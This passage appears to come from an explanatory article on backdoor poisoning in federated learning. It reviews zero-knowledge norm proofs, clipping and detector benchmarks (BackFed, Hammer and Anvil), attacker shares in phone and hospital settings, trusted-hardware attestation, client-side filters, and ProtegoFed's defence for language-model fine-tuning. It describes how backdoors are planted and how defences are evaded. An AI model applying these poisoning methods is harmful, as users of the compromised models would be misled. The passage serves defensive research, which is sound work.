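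Suppose an update has two weights, (3, 4), and its length can be at most 6. Its squared length is 25, which is 11 below the limit of 36, and 11 in binary is 1011. The client commits to these four digits, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference between 36 and the squared length. The server sees neither the digits nor the update. The update (6, 4) has a squared length of 52, and 36 − 52 is negative, so no binary digits can represent it and the client can't produce a valid proof. The arithmetic wraps around, so a huge number could pass for a small one unless the client also proves that each weight lies within a limited range. Finally, the client must prove that the update it committed to is the one it contributes to the secure sum.

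These proofs used to be slow. In *RoFL* (2021), the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and combine the commitments for an update with 262,000 weights. For 1,000 phones, that comes to more than five hours of computation per round.

Researchers have since made these checks more efficient in several ways. To enforce a bound on individual weights, *RoFL* checks only a random sample of them. If at least 0.5% of the weights in a malicious update exceed the bound, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them with a probability of only one in 100 million. If the share is smaller, the sample must be larger to give the same assurance. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) instead estimates the length of the whole update from its components along random directions. With 1,000 directions, such an estimate is typically within about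 4.5% of the true squared length, however many weights the update has. An update slightly over the bound may pass, but longer updates are less likely to.

In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) report that the server can check each additional client in a few milliseconds. Their protocol needs three exchanges of messages between the server and the clients, however many clients there are. The best earlier protocol with the same protection needed 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each exchange. The new protocol computes a sum up to 8.9 times as fast, although each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. It also removes malicious clients from the sum and continues, whereas some older protocols had to abandon the sum once they detected a disruption. Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and their test settings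 allow for at most 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts.

With such a system, an operator can limit every client's influence and still keep each update private, which the server-side detectors discussed earlier can't do. However, a valid proof shows only that the update is short enough, and an edge-case backdoor can fit within the bound.

### Clipping against detection in recent tests

Dao and colleagues tested clipping and many other defences under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten per round. In one attack, the malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled their updates for model replacement. In the other, they sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. Both attacks used a fixed pixel pattern. The table shows the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

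| Defence | One round, scaled updates | 300 rounds, unscaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping eliminated the scaled attack but did little against the patient one, because updates of ordinary length pass through the bound nearly unchanged. Krum showed the opposite pattern. It tended to select one of the scaled malicious updates because they resembled one another so closely.

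Detectors were also unreliable against the unscaled attack. With FLAME, the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than with plain averaging. Multi-Krum lowered the rate to 12.2%, but the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

In training runs without attackers, clipping reduced accuracy the least of these defences, from 74.8% with plain averaging to 73.3%. Accuracy fell to 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. An operator who expects no attack can therefore still justify clipping, but would find it harder to justify Krum or the median.

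Attacks that adjust the trigger during training were the hardest to stop. One of them, IBA, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against clipping, Krum and all six detectors in the benchmark. Poisoning doesn't account for all of that success, because Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned updates.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested defences against an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client among 20 defeated clipping, with an attack success rate of 90% and main-task accuracy of 88%. One client also defeated Krum. Two clients defeated FLAME, with a success rate of 56%, and four defeated a detector called Multi-Metrics. Assuming that the attacker sees honest updates is unrealistic,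 but this matters little for the clipping result, because that attack only requires knowing the clipping bound.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that clipping and detection both work against updates that differ a lot from honest ones but let small deviations through. Small deviations tend to leave a weak backdoor, which the server can remove by training the global model a little further on clean data. This extra training fails against strong backdoors, so the researchers combine it with a defence against large deviations. An attack then has to deviate little enough to pass that defence and still leave a backdoor strong enough to survive the extra training.

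Three such combinations withstood every attack in their tests. However, the same team designed the defence and its strongest attacker, and the server needed a clean dataset of 2,000 pictures (4% of the training data) in the main case. All three combinations also use a detector (FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics) for the first step, so the server must see every client's update. Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates and would have to rely on clipping alone for that step. None of the three does this, although FLAME also clips the updates it accepts.

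## Do these attacks work under the conditions of real deployments?

The attack results discussed so far come from simulations. Researchers divide a public dataset among simulated clients, decide how many are malicious, and plant the backdoor themselves. These experiments can show what an attacker would need, but not whether anyone has attacked a deployed system. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that nobody has, because an operator who uses secure aggregation can't trace a malicious update to a client, and a keyboard backdoored to suggest one restaurant too often looks much like one with an ordinary bias.

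The share of malicious clients is the laboratory assumption that is easiest to compare with reality. In the BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls 10% of all clients. On the keyboard with ten million phones, the attacker would have to control one million of them.

### A thousand phones and one hospital

Suppose instead that 0.01% of the ten million phones are malicious, which is still 1,000 phones. If the server selects 1,000 phones at random per round, the average number of malicious clients in a round is

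1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

About 90% of rounds then contain no malicious client. Two or more appear together in about one round in 210, and four or more in one in 260,000. An attack that needs four malicious clients in the same round, each with its own part of a trigger or share of a scaled update, could almost never be carried out.

Now take ten hospitals that train a model together, with every hospital in every round and one of them malicious.

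| | Ten million phones, 0.01% malicious | Ten hospitals, one malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1,000 | 1 |
| Malicious clients per round, on average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rounds with at least one malicious client | About 1 in 10 | All |
| Weight of one unscaled update in its round | 0.1% | 10% |
| Malicious share of the average over many rounds | 0.01% | 10% |
| Scaling factor for full model replacement | 1,000 | 10 |

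The single hospital has 1,000 times as much influence on the average as the thousand phones together. Most published experiments are much more like the hospitals than the phones, so their success rates are better evidence about small consortia than about phone deployments.

An attacker may find it harder to get into the consortium, though. Anyone can buy a phone, whereas the hospitals know one another and can sign contracts and inspect each other's systems. The server also sees the same ten clients in every round, which helps a defence that tracks clients over time.

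The phone calculation assumes that the server draws from all phones with equal probability. In practice it can only draw from available phones, and a malicious phone can always be available. If only 5% of honest phones are ready at a given moment but all 1,000 malicious ones are, the malicious share rises to about 0.2%, or two malicious clients per round instead of 0.1. An operator assessing a system's exposure should therefore consider which phones take part as well as the number of installations.

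Whether an average of 0.1 malicious clients per round is enough depends on the attack. If the server accepts updates of any size, model replacement needs only one malicious client, and one will be selected after about ten rounds on average. With norm clipping, or with data poisoning alone, the attacker has to build up the backdoor using updates that make up only a ten-thousandth of the average.

### Does a result about untargeted attacks carry over?

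*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) concludes that federated learning in production is highly robust to poisoning, even with simple defences. The paper's first version (2021) objects that earlier studies often assumed impractically high shares of compromised clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of a large deployed system and perhaps an interest in a reassuring answer.

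They focus, however, on untargeted attacks. Their argument about the number of attackers also applies to backdoors, since an attacker's goal doesn't change how rare malicious clients are. But honest clients also protect accuracy by continually correcting the weights that the main task uses, and a backdoor's target may lack that protection.

The single-weight formula from the comparison of data and model poisoning shows how much this matters. A weight settles at s/(s + h) of the way to the attacker's target, where s is the pull of the malicious updates and h the pull of the honest ones. With 0.01% malicious clients and unscaled updates, s is about 0.0001. If honest clients use the weight constantly and h is 0.1, the weight settles about 0.1% of the way to the target. If the weight belongs to a phrase that hardly anyone types and h is also 0.0001, it settles halfway, but covering half of that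 distance takes about 3,500 rounds.

These values of h are invented, but a model under realistic attack can acquire a backdoor for a rare input while keeping its accuracy. The conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues is therefore good evidence about damage to the main task but weak evidence about task-specific backdoors.

### What BackFed tested

Studies that test backdoors directly have seldom used the same conditions. According to Dao and colleagues, they differ in how many clients are malicious, how often those clients take part, how much of their data is poisoned and how unevenly the honest data is spread. BackFed, an attempt to test all the attacks under the same conditions, contains 14 attacks and 17 defences, with image, sentiment and next-word tasks.

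In the main image experiments, the attack starts after the global model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds without attackers to test how long the backdoor survives. The server selects clients at random, and any malicious client it picks poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. Malicious clients can exchange triggers and updates, but they don't know the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients' data. The server has access to every update but has no clean data of its own.

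Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code of earlier work. Most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the picture, but a real attacker would have to alter the picture before that. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training, allowed pixel values that the researchers consider impossible, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. An error in the code for 3DFed, another attack, severely weakened the detector it was supposed to evade. Neurotoxin trained and tested its backdoor on the same data, which may have made the attack look more effective than it would be on new inputs. The researchers acknowledge that their own code may also contain errors.

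### Attacks that did worse

Each cell below gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with plain averaging of client updates. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits split among 3,550 clients, each holding one person's writing.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Pattern split among the malicious clients | 37.8% | 0.2% |
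| Rare natural inputs | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Pattern optimised during training (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Pattern produced by a trained generator (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% |

Random sampling weakened the split trigger most. Its inventors had all malicious clients take part together at fixed intervals, so the server always received the parts of the trigger in the same round. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 test, a round contains one malicious client on average, a third of rounds contain none, and fewer than one in 100 contain four. When Dao and colleagues restored the original schedule, the split trigger worked better and lasted longer. No attacker could count on such a schedule on a phone network, where four malicious clients would take part in the same round once in 260,000 rounds.

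Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors durable, plant backdoors that are easier to erase when the malicious clients have different datasets. Earlier tests had given them all the same data. With different data, each client hides the backdoor in different weights, and together they cover more of the weights that honest clients also change, so honest training erases the backdoor more easily. An attacker who controls the malicious clients' devices could copy one dataset to all of them, so this mainly hinders data poisoners who can't coordinate.

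Dao and colleagues say that backdoors that use rare inputs generally last longer than those that use fixed patterns. Their results on FEMNIST support this, with the success rate staying above 50% for 198 rounds after the rare-input attack and 48 rounds after the fixed-pattern attack. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 50% for 0 rounds after the rare-input attack and 263 after the fixed-pattern attack. But the rare-input attack peaked at only 50.5% on CIFAR-10, so even slight fading would have taken it below 50%, and this measure couldn't show whether the backdoor lasted.

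The global learning rate, which the operator sets, also affects these attacks. A high rate helped the attacker plant the fixed-pattern backdoor quickly, but the backdoor also faded faster once the attack stopped. A low rate had the opposite effect. The researchers recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

Time limits could stop some attacks. Because phones are slow and the server can't wait for all of them, a deployed system may drop any client that misses a deadline. IBA is vulnerable to this because each malicious client keeps training its trigger generator until the backdoor works well enough locally. Attacks with changing triggers also need time to pass each new version between clients. BackFed lets its users set a deadline, but Dao and colleagues don't report how a deadline affects IBA's success rate. An attacker could, however, do part of the work before the server selects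 the client.

### Defences that did worse

Several defences left the model more vulnerable than plain averaging did. With the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, 81.0% with RFA, 82.6% with the trimmed mean and 86.5% with FoolsGold. The aggregation rules may not explain the whole difference. Under plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate rose less and the backdoor lasted much longer. A low global learning rate has the same effects, and it is unclear from the paper whether every rule changed the model equally fast.

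Dao and colleagues identify Robust Learning Rate as one of the few defences that partly stopped the optimised triggers. For each weight, it checks how many clients agree on the direction of the change, and reverses the change if too few do. On CIFAR-10, it reduced A3FL's success rate to 64.5% and IBA's to 60.8%. However, neither this defence nor FoolsGold could be deployed in this form, because models trained with them from the start were inaccurate even without attackers. Accuracy was 27.9% with Robust Learning Rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging.

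The detectors were inconsistent. The first two columns of figures show the share of malicious updates each detector caught during the fixed-pattern attack, and the last shows the share of honest updates it flagged in rounds without attackers.

| Detector | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Caught, FEMNIST | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
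| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 5% |

DeepSight detected almost all the malicious updates on one dataset and almost none on the other, and Multi-Krum did roughly the reverse. Multi-Krum was given the number of malicious updates in advance, so it flagged nobody when that number was zero, which makes its perfect score in the last column an artefact. BackdoorIndicator flagged nearly every honest client when there was no attack. On the phone keyboard, nine rounds in ten contain no malicious client, so the last column would show how a detector performs in most rounds.

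### How far the benchmark is from a deployment

The language tests come closest to the keyboard in number of clients, with 83,293 in the Reddit task and 660,120 in the sentiment task. Model replacement kept the attack success rate above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. On the sentiment task, main-task accuracy dropped by more than three points when the attack began and then gradually recovered.

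But 10% of clients were malicious here too. On Reddit that means about 8,300 people, with ten among the 100 clients in every round. If 0.01% were malicious, there would be eight, and the server would select about two malicious clients in the entire 200-round attack. The malicious clients also scaled their updates, which norm clipping would largely prevent. These results show that word-prediction models can retain a backdoor for a long time, but they give little indication of how many phones an attacker would need to insert it.

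Dao and colleagues list further differences between their experiments and real deployments. They use a fixed set of clients, whereas real clients come and go. They did not test on medical records or sensor data, and differences between real organisations can be greater than those in the benchmark. All their models have fewer than 20 million weights.

### Trusted hardware checks the program, not the data

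An operator can also try to make model poisoning impossible. Wehbi and colleagues, who proposed the reputation-based defence described earlier, consider model replacement less realistic than repeated poisoning because an attacker usually needs high-privilege access to replace the global model unnoticed. Model replacement does not mathematically require access to the server, but the attacker must change how the client's software behaves. Trusted hardware on the client can make that considerably harder.

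Remote attestation on a phone would work roughly as follows. The training program runs in a protected part of the processor that other software can't read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, then signs both the fingerprint and the finished update with a key that never leaves the chip. The server accepts the update only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved program.

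If an attacker edits the program to train for longer, its fingerprint changes, and multiplying the update by 1,000 after training invalidates the signature. The server rejects the update in either case. As long as the hardware is secure, the attacker can only poison the training data.

Attestation doesn't verify that the training text is genuine. If someone types "my favorite restaurant is" 500 times, each time followed by the same name, the approved program trains on those sentences correctly and the hardware signs the result. Malware outside the protected area might feed the program such sentences without anyone typing, so an attacker could still poison the training data on many phones with little effort.

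In the 2018 comparisons, data poisoning needed at least 20 times as many clients as model poisoning, so attestation would be very valuable to a server that accepts updates of any size. Attestation would add less if the server already used norm clipping.

The new Gboard system trains on trusted hardware on Google's side, so phones produce no updates for an attacker to tamper with. In principle, the protected training program could also clip each user's contribution or search it for attacks without showing it to Google's staff, which would ease the conflict between inspection and privacy. The program would still need a good way to recognise poisoned text.

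### A filter helps only if the client runs it

*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that searches for poisoned images on the client before training. For each class, the client temporarily adds a harmless mark to its pictures, reduces each one to a few numbers that capture the main differences among the pictures, and divides them into two groups. It treats the larger group as clean.

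The filter acts only if the groups are clearly separate. For each picture, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the pictures in the other group. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 1, the score is 0.95 if b = 20 and 0.5 if b = 2. The client accepts the division only if the average score exceeds 0.9. It then removes the harmless marks, discards the smaller group, and blurs the suspected trigger area in the remaining pictures that most resemble the discarded ones.

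The researchers tested the filter on traffic signs from Germany and Belgium, with a small triangle as the trigger. In every round, 30% of the selected clients were malicious, or 12 out of 40 in the German tests with uneven data. In one of these tests, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time with plain averaging. With the filter, its success rate had fallen to roughly zero by round 200, and main-task accuracy was about 90%. In most experiments, the attack success rate ended between 0 and 5%.

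These clients poisoned their data but still ran the filter. A model poisoner would skip it, just as malicious clients can skip adding the noise in local differential privacy. Wehbi and colleagues therefore place the filter inside a trusted execution environment, where the client can't alter it. Attestation would have to cover both the filter and the training program, because otherwise an attacker could run the filter and then train on the unfiltered data. The experiments measure the filter's effect on accuracy and attack success, but don't test whether an attacker could get around the hardware.

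Even an attested filter can miss poisoned data. It assumes that the larger group of pictures in a class is clean, but an attacker who controls the client's data can make poisoned pictures the majority. Blurring a patch also doesn't stop backdoors triggered by green cars or by a sentence. The filter makes most sense for honest clients who have collected poisoned data without knowing it, since they have good reason to run it.

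### When every client is honest and the data is not

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together may be in this position. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, consider companies that each hold questions and answers gathered from users or outside suppliers. The companies train a shared model to follow instructions without exchanging this data. They use a technique called LoRA, which keeps the large model fixed and trains only a small set of added weights, and the server averages these weights. The attackers are users or suppliers who slip poisoned examples into the data the companies collect. Neither the companies nor the server is malicious.

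In the main experiments, the researchers divided each of four question-answering datasets evenly among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's examples. The backdoor made the model append an invitation to click a malicious link. The table shows the attack success rates when the trigger was a sentence about having watched a 3D film last weekend.

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | Median | FreqFed | ProtegoFed |
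|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 95.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 94.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 0% |
| CoQA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| NQ | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |

FreqFed, a detector that groups updates by their frequency patterns, was no better than the much older rules. All three look for clients that differ from the majority, and here no client does. In the earlier example with five clients, the median kept the backdoor's weight at zero because four clients didn't change it. If all five raise that weight by 0.5, the median is 0.5. Averaging doesn't dilute the backdoor either, since every update changes the weight in the same direction. The backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned and was strong at around 10%.

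Zhao and colleagues' filter examines individual examples instead of clients. Before training, each client calculates how each example would change a small part of the model. It then converts this change into frequencies, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes. A backdoor maps many different questions to one answer. This pattern is simpler than ordinary question answering, so it shows up more in the low frequencies. The client groups its examples by these frequencies and sends the centre of the largest group to the server.

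A client with mostly poisoned data will send the wrong centre. The server therefore groups the centres from all clients, averages those in the largest group and sends the average back. Each client then repeats the grouping with this average included and keeps only the examples in the same group as the average.

The exchange made a large difference in a harder test, where 60% of the clients had 70% of their examples poisoned, using two unrelated backdoors, and the rest had 10% poisoned. Clients found 11% of the poisoned examples when working alone and 99% when using the common centre. This result depends on the two backdoors being different, because otherwise the poisoned clients would form the largest group.

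In the main experiments, the filter found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero for all four datasets and all four trigger types. Accuracy on clean data fell by less than one percentage point. The filter was less precise with the smallest of the nine models tested, where the published scores imply that almost half of the examples it removed were clean. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models still need testing.

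The test against an adaptive attacker is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues linked one trigger to four different outputs to make the backdoor look less simple, and the filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But this backdoor worked just 0.75% of the time even without a defence. Disguising the backdoor this way ruined the attack, but a better disguise might exist.

The researchers also added malicious clients that skipped the filter and sent the server misleading centres. Honest clients still found at least 99% of their own poisoned examples when 40% of clients were malicious. But the malicious updates still went into the average, and the backdoor succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed reduced the success rate to zero, because the attackers were again a minority that differed from the rest. FreqFed needs access to each client's update, so the combination can't run under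 ordinary secure aggregation.
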